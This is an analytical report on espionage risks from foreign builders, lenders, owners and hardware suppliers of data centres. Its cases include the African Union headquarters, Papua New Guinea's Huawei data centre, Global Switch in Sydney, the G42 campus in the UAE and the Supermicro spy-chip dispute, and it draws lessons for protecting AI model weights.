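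Someone other than Huawei could have used the access that Chinese workers had to the building. Chinese contractors knew its layout and fitted it out, and Chinese technicians helped to maintain its systems. An intelligence service might have recruited one of them, or obtained a password, without telling Huawei. Charles Clancy, a former NSA researcher, told the US Congress that China's military could have installed its own tools without the supplier's knowledge or cooperation. The NSA did something similar when it altered Cisco's routers in transit.

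The AU may instead have suffered an ordinary intrusion, in which hackers found a flaw and broke in from outside. New America considers this plausible because British reviewers found many vulnerabilities in Huawei's code. The hackers may still have worked for the Chinese state, but they would not have needed help from whoever built or equipped the headquarters. An insider can make a break-in quicker and harder to detect, even if a determined state could manage without one. The China Global South Project's *China Accused (Again) of Spying on the African Union* therefore goes too far in concluding that it doesn't matter who built the headquarters, because China would have found a way in regardless.

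Examining the affected servers might have helped distinguish between these explanations. Malicious code in the software Huawei delivered would point to the company. A maintenance account logging in at midnight would suggest that someone had misused legitimate access, and traces of a known hacking tool would suggest an intrusion. However, a careful attacker could fake or erase any of these signs. If the AU examined the servers before replacing them, it has not released the results.

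### What the AU did next

The AU bought its own servers and declined China's offer to configure them, according to Le Monde. The refusal may have mattered as much as the purchase, since whoever configures a server can secretly keep access to it. The Financial Times reported that the AU now encrypted all its electronic communications and no longer sent them through Ethio Telecom, Ethiopia's state-run operator. Privacy International reports that the most senior officials also received foreign telephone lines, and that people connected with the AU believed others besides China were watching the building.

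Cave found an $85,406 contract for firewalls and a July 2018 tender for another firewall to protect the data centre. These show that the AU was spending money on security, but they are weak confirmation of the theft because any large organisation buys firewalls. According to a tender document from the same period, the new conference centre still used ZTE and Huawei technology, so the AU had apparently replaced its servers but kept its Chinese suppliers.

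The AU soon moved closer to Huawei. On 31 May 2019, the same month the United States restricted sales of American technology to the company, Huawei announced a new cooperation agreement with the AU. According to Xinhua, the agreement ran for three years and covered broadband, cloud computing, 5G, artificial intelligence and cyber-security. Philippe Wang, a Huawei vice-president, said the AU had fully audited its computer systems and that the findings contradicted the press reports, as quoted in Africanews' *Africa further embraces China's Huawei as it battles Trump onslaught* (2019).

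A thorough audit would be the best evidence in Huawei's favour, but neither party appears to have published one. Its value would depend on who did it and when. The AU replaced its servers in 2017, so a clean result from a later audit would be little evidence about the system Le Monde described.

The allegations did not stop Huawei's business in Africa from growing. It has relationships with more than 25 African countries, according to Georgetown University's *Huawei Helping or Hindering African Countries Secure Their Data Sovereignty*. Senegal's president ordered his government to move all its data to a data centre that Huawei built. This weakens Lane's argument that customers would punish the company, at least where the accusation remains unproven.

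### The camera footage

In January 2020 the AU discovered another theft. Reuters' *Suspected Chinese hackers stole camera footage from African Union* (2020) reports that intruders had been copying video from security cameras in offices, corridors, car parks and meeting rooms. An internal memo seen by Reuters attributed the theft to a Chinese hacking group known as Bronze President. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of the African Union* (2020) calls the group Mustang Panda and lists China as the suspected sponsor.

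A researcher looking through the hackers' old infrastructure saw traffic between it and the AU, and on 17 January Japan's Computer Emergency Response Team, which handles reports of cyberattacks, emailed the AU a warning. Within days AU staff had traced the traffic to servers in a basement. The intruders had hidden the video in the normal flow of data during business hours and paused for lunch. AU staff interrupted the copying, but according to the memo, the amount lost could not be estimated and the hackers could easily return.

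This episode is much better documented than the first. Koichiro Komiyama of the Japanese team confirmed under his own name that he had sent the warning. The security company Secureworks confirmed that the internet domain belonged to the group, and said it had strong evidence that the group operated from China. This does not prove that the Chinese government ordered the theft. China's mission to the AU replied that the AU had never mentioned being hacked, and the AU's spokesperson did not answer Reuters' questions.

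A former AU official also told Reuters that Le Monde's 2018 article was accurate. He remained anonymous, so his word adds only a little to the earlier evidence. He also explained why the AU might keep quiet about a real theft. China helped keep the organisation running, and Chinese technicians had quickly repaired the network when a power failure knocked out part of it that June. "Attacking the Chinese, for us, it's a very bad idea," he said. A victim that depends on the suspect for repairs may not complain, so the lack of an official protest is poor evidence that nothing happened.

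### What watching the traffic achieved

The 2020 theft is weak evidence for the lesson people usually draw from the AU's experience, which is not to let a rival state build one's headquarters. The servers involved were in Building C, part of an older complex across the road from the Chinese-built conference centre, and the intruders appear to have broken in over the internet. Avoiding a Chinese builder would not have protected those servers, although it might have prevented the earlier theft if the builder or supplier played a part in it.

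According to Le Monde, AU staff discovered the first theft by noticing data leaving at a strange hour, not by opening a server or reading its code. A later search found the microphones. Traffic can reveal a theft even if it does not show how the thief got in, so monitoring it is useful to an owner who cannot fully inspect the equipment.

Monitoring traffic was also a slow and unreliable way to detect copying. The reported transfers went on for five years even though they happened when hardly anyone was at work. In 2020, intruders copied files during busy working hours, and AU staff didn't notice until someone saw the traffic from the other end. Monitoring works only if somebody, preferably someone who doesn't work for the supplier, knows what normal traffic looks like and checks it regularly.

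An AI company would need to detect spying sooner than the AU did. A spy reading an organisation's documents gains more with each night of access, so even a late discovery limits the loss. But a spy stealing model weights needs to copy them only once, so some proposals for protecting the weights would limit how much data can leave the building.

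## Foreign lenders and owners: Papua New Guinea, Global Switch and the Gulf

The African Union got money, a building and most of its computers from China, so it is unclear how much the money alone would have mattered. These roles are easier to separate elsewhere. A Chinese state bank lent Papua New Guinea the money for a national data centre that Huawei built. Chinese investors bought into Global Switch, a company whose Sydney buildings held Australian defence files. In the Gulf, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building a very large AI campus with American partners, and its state funds are buying shares in American AI companies.

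A lender or investor starts with legal rights. Those rights may lead to physical access to the machines, information about how a site works, or only leverage over the people who run it.

### The data centre in Port Moresby

In September 2010 Telikom PNG, a state-owned telecoms company, signed a contract with Huawei to connect government offices across Papua New Guinea and build a central data centre in the capital, Port Moresby. Three months later the Export-Import Bank of China (China Eximbank), a state bank, agreed to fund the project by lending the government 359 million yuan, about $53 million, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 359 million government concessional loan*. Huawei completed the project in July 2014, but the data centre did not open until 2018, shortly before the city hosted a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders.

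The data centre quickly fell into disrepair. The government had not set aside enough money to run it, so software licences expired and nobody replaced the worn-out batteries. PNG asked Australia for help, which led to a security review. PNG's National Cyber Security Centre commissioned the review, Australia's foreign ministry paid for it, and a contractor the ministry had hired in 2019 wrote the 65-page report. The Australian Financial Review described the report in August 2020.

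The contractor found that the data centre's layout did not match the intended design. The core switches, which carry traffic between the other machines, were not behind the firewalls meant to screen connections to them. Someone could therefore have connected from outside without the firewalls registering it. Huawei had also installed an encryption method that experts had considered "openly broken" for two years. Support for the firewalls had ended in 2016, before the centre opened. The contractor was highly confident that "data flows could be easily intercepted", as the NZ Herald quoted the report.

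Huawei replied that the project "complies with appropriate industry standards and the requirements of the customer". If PNG's officials approved the final layout, they share responsibility for the departure from the design. Handover records, which list what a customer checked and accepted, could show whether they approved it, but the published accounts mention none.

The Australian Financial Review presented the report as the first document to show Huawei's complicity in Chinese espionage. The reported findings show only that an outsider could have intercepted the government's data, not that anyone did. The NZ Herald suggested that the project might simply have been underfunded and badly planned. That fits the dates for the firewalls, which were still supported when Huawei finished work in 2014, but delay does not explain the broken encryption or the misplaced switches. Those were either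 careless or deliberate, and it is impossible to tell which from the flaws alone. Finite State had the same problem when it examined Huawei's firmware.

Australia was not a neutral sponsor of the report, because it had barred Huawei from its national broadband network in 2012 and later from its 5G networks. But any competent engineer could check where a switch is connected, and Huawei's reply did not dispute any of the findings. A spy would have found little in the Port Moresby data centre anyway, because few departments had moved their files there.

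### Who should pay for it

PNG's minister for communications technology, Timothy Masiu, called the data centre a failed investment, according to Moi's article *Masiu* in the PNG newspaper The National. More than 40 public agencies had once used some part of the service, but only a handful still did. Masiu blamed underfunded maintenance and the lack of a policy for using the centre, and said the technology had been state-of-the-art when the previous government chose it.

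PNG still had to repay the loan. The Strategist's *China's 'debt-trap diplomacy' is about to challenge Papua New Guinea—and Australia* (2020) reports that the responsible minister suggested PNG should not have to, since the centre barely worked. But PNG's complaint was against the builder, not the bank that lent the money, and faults in a builder's work do not normally cancel the loan that paid for it, even when the builder and the bank come from the same country.

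China Eximbank suspended PNG's debt payments for the first half of 2021 as part of the relief that the G20 countries agreed during the pandemic, according to AidData's *China Eximbank suspends debt service payments from Government of Papua New Guinea*. The suspension was therefore not a concession over the data centre.

The larger worry was that China might later seek concessions in return for extending or forgiving PNG's communications loans, as The Strategist warned. PNG's minister for state enterprises said the country owed China more than 1.6 billion kina (about A$621 million) for communications projects alone, most of which Huawei had carried out. None of these accounts describes the bank asking for access to the data centre or its contents. However, AidData lists the terms of the loan as unknown, so the contract may contain rights that outsiders haven't seen.

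PNG kept up its ties with Huawei. It signed a technology cooperation agreement with China in April 2024, according to the Lowy Institute's *Beneath the surface of Pacific digital infrastructure investments*, and Masiu visited Huawei's headquarters that July. In March 2026 Telikom PNG launched a new AI data centre. The Huawei centre should have made it unnecessary to store the country's data abroad, but Telikom's chief executive, Amos Tepi, said this had gone on for many years, as Vela reported in *PNG launches sovereign AI data centre to boost digital independence* (2026).

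If anyone gained access to PNG's files, they did so through Huawei's work as the builder. The bank made that work possible and perhaps made it harder for the government to complain.

### Chinese investors in a Sydney data centre

Global Switch, a London-based company, owned two adjoining data centres in Ultimo, an inner suburb of Sydney. Australia's Department of Defence signed a ten-year lease there in 2010. Government rules allowed private data centres like these to hold files classified up to Secret, but not Top Secret.

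In December 2016 Aldersgate Investments sold 49% of its subsidiary Global Switch to a Chinese consortium called Elegant Jubilee for $4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Defence files to be moved out of data hub after Chinese buy-in* (2017). Australia's Foreign Investment Review Board, which advises the treasurer on foreign purchases, investigated the deal, and the government set conditions. Among other things, the government sought an assurance that Aldersgate would continue to own and operate the whole Australian business.

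The result was an unusual split in ownership. According to Allens (2024), the law firm that advised on the later sale, Global Switch kept the economic benefit of the Australian business, while its former owner kept legal title. The Australian business also had to operate separately from the rest of the group. In principle, the Chinese investors could share in its profits but not direct it.

In a public statement, Defence secretary Greg Moriarty listed the department's own barriers inside the building: guards on duty at all hours, cameras, alarms, hardened walls and a secure gateway for network traffic (Moriarty, 2021). He added that foreign investment conditions could restrict non-Australians' involvement and require staff vetting, and that the board's compliance team monitored Global Switch continuously.

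Global Switch described itself as a property business. Customers rented space and installed their own locked cages and servers, and the company said it had no access to their data. This is a good answer to the fear that a shareholder could read files. But a landlord still knows the building's layout and supplies its electricity and cooling, so it could in principle help an intruder or shut a tenant down. The split in ownership and the staff vetting were meant to deny the Chinese investors that kind of control.

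Defence decided to leave anyway. By June 2017 it planned to move its files to a government-owned site when the lease ended in 2020, at a cost of up to A$200 million.

### Seven years to leave

Defence removed its most sensitive data in May 2020, but had too much left to move before the lease ran out that September. In October it signed a new lease for A$53.5 million and extended another for A$8 million, according to iTnews' *PM defends Defence's delayed Global Switch data centre exit*. It had moved everything out by June 2024, as iTnews' *Defence vacates Global Switch a year ahead of lease expiry* reports. That was a year before the new lease expired and almost four years after the original deadline.

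Other agencies also had to leave Global Switch, and four of them, including the Department of Home Affairs and the companies regulator, spent A$115 million doing so, according to documents cited in iTnews' *Home Affairs, ASIC, ACMA leave Global Switch data centre* (2022). Data Center Dynamics reported that the Australian Taxation Office signed a ten-year, A$73 million contract with an Australian-owned data centre company.

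| Tenant | Departure | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defence | Most sensitive data by May 2020, the rest by June 2024 | Forecast of up to A$200 million in 2017, plus later leases |
| Home Affairs and three other agencies | June and July 2022 | A$115 million |
| Taxation Office | Planned by 2022 | A$73 million for ten years at the new site |

These figures give an idea of what a change of shareholder can cost a tenant, but they cannot simply be added up, because some cover removal and others cover rent.

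The Chinese investors raised their stake from 49% to almost full ownership in 2019, before Defence had removed even its most sensitive data. A minority shareholder in a data centre may therefore gain control before a tenant can leave.

Officials said throughout that the data was safe. Andrew Hastie, the assistant defence minister, told parliament that the government kept full control of it (Hastie, 2021, *House of Representatives Canberra, ACT Wednesday 2 June 2021*). But he also said that he would never have allowed the arrangement if he had been making the decisions years earlier, and that he was asking the department for regular updates because he would not just take its word. Neither he nor Moriarty suggested that anyone had stolen anything. Australia seems to have paid to avoid relying on safeguards indefinitely, without any evidence that they had failed.

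The site is now Australian-owned. HMC Capital, an Australian asset manager, agreed in October 2024 to buy the business and later placed it in a listed fund, DigiCo Infrastructure REIT. Allens puts the price at A$2.12 billion, while *China-linked investors offload Sydney data centre for $2b* gives A$1.92 billion and names the steelmaker Jiangsu Shagang as the controlling owner before the sale.

In August 2025 the Department of Home Affairs gave DigiCo's Sydney data centre its highest certification for hosting government data (Pollock, *DigiCo's Sydney data centre becomes 'certified strategic' by Home Affairs*, 2025). Home Affairs had left the same buildings three years earlier because of who owned them. DigiCo has since been expanding the site, according to *DigiCo posts positive FY26 results, shakes up leadership team* (Pollock and Gliddon, 2026).

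An AI company in the same position could delete its model weights from a rented building in much less time than Defence needed. But it would have trouble finding somewhere else to run them, because large data centres with enough power are scarce.

### How governments review ownership

Ownership review lets a government examine a foreign purchase and approve it, block it or attach conditions. The United States does this through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that the Treasury chairs. The committee can negotiate safeguards with the buyer or recommend that the president stop the deal.

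CFIUS originally reviewed only deals that gave a foreign investor control of an American business. A 2018 law also lets it review some minority investments in businesses that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It has jurisdiction over these investments, whatever the size of the stake, if the investor gets access to non-public technical information, a board seat or the right to observe board meetings, or a say in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data.

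An ordinary loan is not by itself subject to CFIUS review, even if the borrower offers its property as security. The committee may review the loan if the borrower defaults, or is about to, and the foreign lender could take control as a result. It may also review a loan that gives the lender rights more typical of a shareholder, such as the right to appoint directors.

What each kind of backer normally gets depends on its contract, but there is a usual pattern:

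| Position | Physical access | Information | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender being repaid on time | None | Financial reports | The prospect of further loans |
| Lender after a default | Possible, if the site is security for the loan | Detailed records during negotiations | Considerable, including a forced sale |
| Minority investor without a board seat | None | Financial reports | The prospect of further investment |
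| Minority investor with a board seat | Perhaps escorted visits | Plans, budgets and security incidents | A vote, and further investment |
| Controlling owner who is only a landlord | Plant rooms and shared areas, but not tenants' cages | Building plans and power use | Control of power, cooling and leases |

An ordinary minority stake is therefore a poor way to get at model weights directly, but it can work well for learning which supplier the company will use next or how worried its managers are about security.

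Governments usually review ownership when someone buys a business, so a company that builds a new data centre may escape review. After a review, governments also have to check for years that the owner is keeping its promises. CFIUS has no authority over a data centre in another country, even if it runs American models on American chips.

### G42 and its Chinese equipment

The UAE is an American partner, so American officials have focused on whether China could obtain American technology through it. Their main concern was G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, was also the UAE's national security adviser. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House of Representatives' committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42 over alleged links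 to Chinese military companies. G42 denied the allegations.

G42 had already begun to cut its ties with China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not keep working with both China and the United States. G42 later said it had sold its investments in China.

In April 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board. The two companies signed a binding security agreement, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. A minority stake can evidently bring considerable influence if the investor has something the company badly needs. Here the investor was American, and Washington welcomed its influence.

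The public evidence that G42 has removed the Huawei equipment comes largely from G42 itself. American officials may have seen more, and their later willingness to let G42 buy advanced chips suggests that they were satisfied. But they also had commercial and diplomatic reasons to approve the sales, so their approval does not independently confirm the removal.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. G42 was to lead a consortium with American partners and start with a 1-gigawatt data centre, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). A week later OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster on the campus that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate.

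That division of work was a security condition. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said American companies would run the data centres. The UAE also promised to prevent American chips from being diverted, and the two governments agreed to limit who could use the computers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department gave G42 permission to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. It required security measures and regular reports as part of the approval, but described them only in general terms.

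These conditions are mainly meant to keep chips and computing power from China. They are less reassuring about the UAE itself. American staff may hold the passwords, but the campus is on Emirati land, is subject to Emirati law, and depends on the UAE for power and protection.

The United States has since relaxed its licensing. On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into A:5, a group of its most trusted export partners. The UAE was the first Arab country to join (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*). G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42, and American companies operating in the UAE no longer need licences for AI chips and servers, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The Emirati government also gained licence-free access (Hawkins, 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*).

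The department gave the UAE's help against Iran as one of its reasons. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). But his company benefits from the change, which also reduces oversight. A licence lets officials examine a sale and attach conditions before the chips leave. Without one, they have to rely more on commitments the companies have already made.

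Construction is behind the most optimistic expectations, but not obviously late. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still gave 2026 as the start date for the first 200 megawatts. On 17 November, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026) still described them only as "supposed to be live this year".

A danger unrelated to China has changed the larger plan. The war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026 led the UAE to reconsider where and how to build, six people familiar with the project told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country now intends to build a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of a single campus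 of about ten square miles. Spreading the computers out makes a missile strike less damaging, but it also adds entrances to guard and cables between sites, which may make spying easier.

Any data centre that answers users' questions with a frontier model must hold a copy of the model's weights. In November 2025 Smith wrote that Microsoft was using its processors in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, so some valuable weights were probably already in the country. He did not say which models Microsoft ran there or how it stored their weights. In May 2024 he had told Reuters that Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate and restricted area inside a data centre for the chips and weights.

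OpenAI will have to make the same kind of decision about using Stargate UAE for each new model. It could keep its newest weights in the United States and run only older or smaller models in Abu Dhabi, but service for users there would be somewhat slower and lower in quality.

American export law does little to restrict sending model weights abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that created an export classification for the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department formally removed the classification in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert by the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

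### Gulf funds as shareholders in AI laboratories

Gulf states also own stakes in companies that make AI models. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala founded in 2024, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in xAI and Anthropic. Sheikh Tahnoon was already chairman of G42 when he became chairman of MGX, so the same official chaired both a shareholder of OpenAI and the company building OpenAI's data centre.

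These are minority stakes, and none of the laboratories has announced that they bring access to weights. In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wanted any Gulf investment to be purely financial. He acknowledged that the prospect of more money later would still give investors some soft power, which could make their requests harder to refuse. He thought placing large training clusters in the region was more dangerous, because it would give its governments power over part of the AI supply chain.

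Amodei's company wanted the money, which gave him a reason to play down the danger, so his admission that investors gain leverage is fairly good evidence. CFIUS would find this leverage hard to detect, because an investor can have it without holding a board seat or asking for anything in writing.

An investor can also have political leverage. Under the July export rule, the Commerce Department will "favorably review" licence applications for semiconductors and servers involving MGX, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC article. MGX had invested $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, using a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family. This does not prove that the investment led to the rule's treatment of MGX. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the export decision and called on Lutnick to testify about the risks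 to national security.

### The November 2026 rule

A Chinese company can also use American chips by renting time on them in another country, without buying them, lending against them or owning any part of the building. The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule against this in November 2026. The department filed it for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final" rule, which means it applies while the public can still comment on it. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

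The rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world, including the UAE, if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. Export rules calculate a chip's figure by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a processor from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. The largest data centres have hundreds of thousands of processors. The rule counts linked sites together, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work between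 them.

The department also requires exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in the embargoed countries owns or controls them, even through other companies, according to the text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). An exporter therefore has to check who owns a data centre as well as where it is, and the data centre has to do the same for the companies renting its machines.

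Ownership checks cover more than the test for needing a licence. Suppose a Chinese fund owns 20% of a software company whose headquarters and parent company are in Japan. The data centre should find that stake, but the stake alone does not appear to make the company Chinese under the remote-access rule. It might still be a reason to ask who will use the computers.

The checks rely on accurate ownership records, but a shareholder can hide behind a nominee or a chain of companies. The owners of Crypto AG did this, and a Swiss police inquiry failed to identify them. A data centre operator has fewer investigative powers than the police, and it also has a commercial reason to keep its customer.

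Even perfect ownership records would not show where a chip is or what it is doing, so some American lawmakers want chips to report their location. The rule is meant to deny computing power to Chinese companies, not to protect model weights or users' data from a data centre's own backers.

Data centres that already provide significant computing power to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence to continue. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve these customers from the rest. Operators will first have to find out who owns their customers.

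## The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to server boards made by the American company Supermicro, and that Apple and Amazon had discovered them. Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips or an altered board. Outsiders have therefore mostly had to decide whom to believe, whereas investigators of confirmed hardware implants, such as those in the Moscow embassy's typewriters, had a device to take apart.

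Supermicro (Super Micro Computer) is based in San Jose, California. It designs server boards and complete servers, and contractors assemble the boards. In 2018 some of that work took place in China.

### What Bloomberg reported in 2018

In September 2015, Amazon bought Elemental Technologies, a video compression company, for $500 million. Amazon had hired outsiders to examine Elemental's servers, which Supermicro supplied. According to SiliconANGLE (2018), Bloomberg reported that the outsiders found a microchip, about the size of a grain of rice, that was not in the boards' original design. In the trade publication DCD's summary of the allegation, Amazon told the FBI, and Apple also found a chip and removed all its Supermicro servers.

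Two officials told Bloomberg that operatives from a unit of the Chinese army had inserted the chips during manufacturing, according to HSToday. The equipment had reportedly reached around 30 companies and several US government agencies. The theory was that Chinese agents had infiltrated the company or one of its contractors without Supermicro's knowledge. Bloomberg did not accuse Supermicro of wrongdoing.

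Bloomberg said it had spent more than a year on the story and conducted over 100 interviews. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2018), it said that 17 individual sources, including government officials and company insiders, had confirmed "the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks". That is a lot of sources, and reporters usually know who their anonymous sources are. But it is unclear from this wording how many of the 17 had seen a chip or a laboratory report, and how many had confirmed only some other part of the story. If several of them had attended the same briefing, their accounts would add little to one another.

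On 9 October Bloomberg published a second article, this time with a named source. According to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro*, the security expert Yossi Appleboum had given Bloomberg documents, analysis and other evidence of a discovery. Readers could now assess the source, but they still had no board to examine. That December, Fleishman (2018) wrote in *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report* that no other news outlet or security researcher had independently confirmed Bloomberg's claims.

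The allegation still hurt Supermicro. Its shares fell by more than 40%, and DCD reports that it moved manufacturing out of China because the story had worried its customers.

### What Apple and Amazon denied

Apple (2018) and Amazon's cloud division, in AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*, both replied on the day the story appeared. They went through it claim by claim:

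| Bloomberg's claim | The company's reply |
|---|---|
| Testers working for Amazon found a chip in Elemental's servers | Amazon commissioned one outside security report, which identified no altered chips or hardware |
| Amazon found more chips in a Beijing data centre and sold the equipment to get rid of it | Amazon never found any. Its Chinese partner already owned the data centre, and new Chinese rules required the transfer of the equipment |
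| Apple found chips in 2015 and reported them to the FBI | Apple never found any and had no contact with the FBI about such an incident |

Apple added that it was not under a gag order. Its recently retired general counsel, Bruce Sewell, told Reuters that he called his counterpart at the FBI in 2017, after Bloomberg told Apple of an open investigation into Supermicro. Sewell said the FBI lawyer called back a day later and told him nobody there knew what the story was about (Faulconbridge and Menn, 2018, *UK cyber security agency backs Apple, Amazon China hack denials*). The FBI lawyer declined to comment, so Sewell is the only source for this account.

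Apple and Amazon had reasons to play down a real discovery, since customers trust them with private data and both do business in China. But a company hiding something can decline to comment or issue a vague denial. Apple and Amazon instead made specific denials that a single leaked document could disprove, and Apple repeated its denial in a letter to Congress. Because both companies are publicly traded, false denials could have caused them serious legal trouble.

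Members of Apple's security staff anonymously told BuzzFeed News much the same. Gizmodo reports that one engineer who took part in the internal investigation said Apple had never received a chip, a board or even an email to examine. It would be inconsistent to discount Bloomberg's sources for being anonymous but not these, although the engineer was describing work they had done themselves.

Apple also guessed how the story might have started. In 2016 it had found an infected driver, software that lets a computer use a device, on one Supermicro server in a laboratory, and concluded that the infection was accidental. Someone who heard about that incident second-hand could have turned it into a story about hardware, though this would not explain what Bloomberg reported about Amazon.

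The denials are strong evidence against the claim that Apple and Amazon found chips, because the companies would know if they had. They are much weaker evidence that no Supermicro board ever contained one, since a company can truthfully deny finding a chip it missed. In a letter to customers on 18 October, Supermicro (2018) acknowledged "the difficulty of proving that something did not happen". But Bloomberg's account of how the chips were discovered depended heavily on Apple and Amazon, so if neither company found any, there is much less reason to believe the chips existed.

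### What officials said

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the eavesdropping agency GCHQ, said the day after publication that "at this stage" it had "no reason to doubt" the two companies' assessments, and invited anyone with credible intelligence to contact it. The US Department of Homeland Security also said it had no reason to doubt the companies, but neither agency offered independent findings.

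US Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen soon told a Senate committee that her department had no evidence to support the article, according to CyberScoop's *U.S. officials say supply-chain threat is ‘very real’*. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said government investigators had found nothing either. Dan Coats, who oversaw the American intelligence agencies, said, "We've seen no evidence of that, but we're not taking anything for granted," according to CyberScoop's *Coats* (2018).

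Supermicro has also cited the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, who told the senators to "be careful what you read". His remark supports the company less than it seems to, because when the committee's chairman asked him whether the story was accurate, he replied that the FBI neither confirms nor denies investigations.

Official denials cannot rule out a hidden operation, because a government that was secretly investigating one might want to mislead the public. But officials could have hidden it by refusing to comment, as Wray did. Nielsen, Coats and Joyce instead said they had seen no evidence. All three also warned about threats to hardware supply chains or worked for agencies that did, so they had little reason to dismiss a good example.

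### The 2021 report

Bloomberg followed up in February 2021 with a longer history of alleged tampering. According to DCD's summary, Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Defense found thousands of its servers sending network data to China in 2010, and traced this to chips on Supermicro boards. Intel reportedly had a similar incident in 2014. The government reportedly took steps to keep Supermicro servers away from classified networks, but left many of the machines unaltered so that China would not realise it had been discovered.

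*Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (Schneier, 2021) quotes a Bloomberg report that the FBI began a counterintelligence investigation around 2012 and obtained warrants to monitor the communications of a small group of Supermicro workers. Bloomberg attributed its account of a long federal inquiry to 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials. If the investigation took place, its findings are not public.

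Several people in the technology industry told Bloomberg that American officials had briefed them about the chips. One, a security executive who had worked at Cisco and Microsoft, said the US Air Force had told him that the chip "was architected onto the final device". If these briefings happened, some officials believed the chips existed, and they may have had good evidence. But the people they briefed could confirm only what they had been told. Matt Tait, a security researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, objected to "third- and fourth-hand sourcing" for so large a claim and said Bloomberg should have published documents or dropped the story. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, thought Tait's was the best of the sceptical replies.

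Hackett noticed that the new article added no support for the original claims about Apple and Amazon, and mentioned those companies only to note that they had called for retractions. Bloomberg had not retracted the 2018 story. It had also mixed other kinds of security incident into the new article. For example, Supermicro (2021) responded to a passage about a website for software updates by saying it had long since replaced the site with a more secure one. A compromised website would be serious, but it would not be evidence that anyone had added a chip to a board.

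Supermicro said in the same statement that the government had never contacted it about any investigation. That is weak evidence, because the FBI would be unlikely to warn a company whose employees it was secretly monitoring. Supermicro also pointed out that several of the agencies Bloomberg named were still buying its products. This is somewhat stronger evidence, although an agency's purchasing office may not know about the agency's secret investigations. According to Supermicro, the NSA told Bloomberg in January 2021 that it could not confirm that the incident described to it had ever occurred.

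A criminal case in 2026 has linked Supermicro with China again, but it concerns the illegal export of servers to China, not implants in servers sold to Americans. Liang (2026) told shareholders and customers in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* that prosecutors had charged three people associated with the company but not the company itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the alleged scheme involved $2.5 billion of business in servers containing Nvidia chips, and that Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts.

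### Why nobody has seen a chip

Security experts disputed some of Bloomberg's technical details, but many accepted that a capable state could alter a server board. That does not make it more likely that China altered Supermicro's boards, because a capable state could alter any other manufacturer's boards too. Evidence for Bloomberg's story would have to be something we would expect to see only if the story were true, such as an altered board with a clear record of where it had been.

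The security expert Bruce Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, called the allegation plausible but did not believe it. He argued that if someone had put malicious chips on large numbers of boards, a photograph of one would already have appeared. He also thought there were easier and less obvious ways to add a backdoor to such equipment. In 2021 he took Bloomberg's second report at face value, although it did not include a photograph of a malicious chip either.

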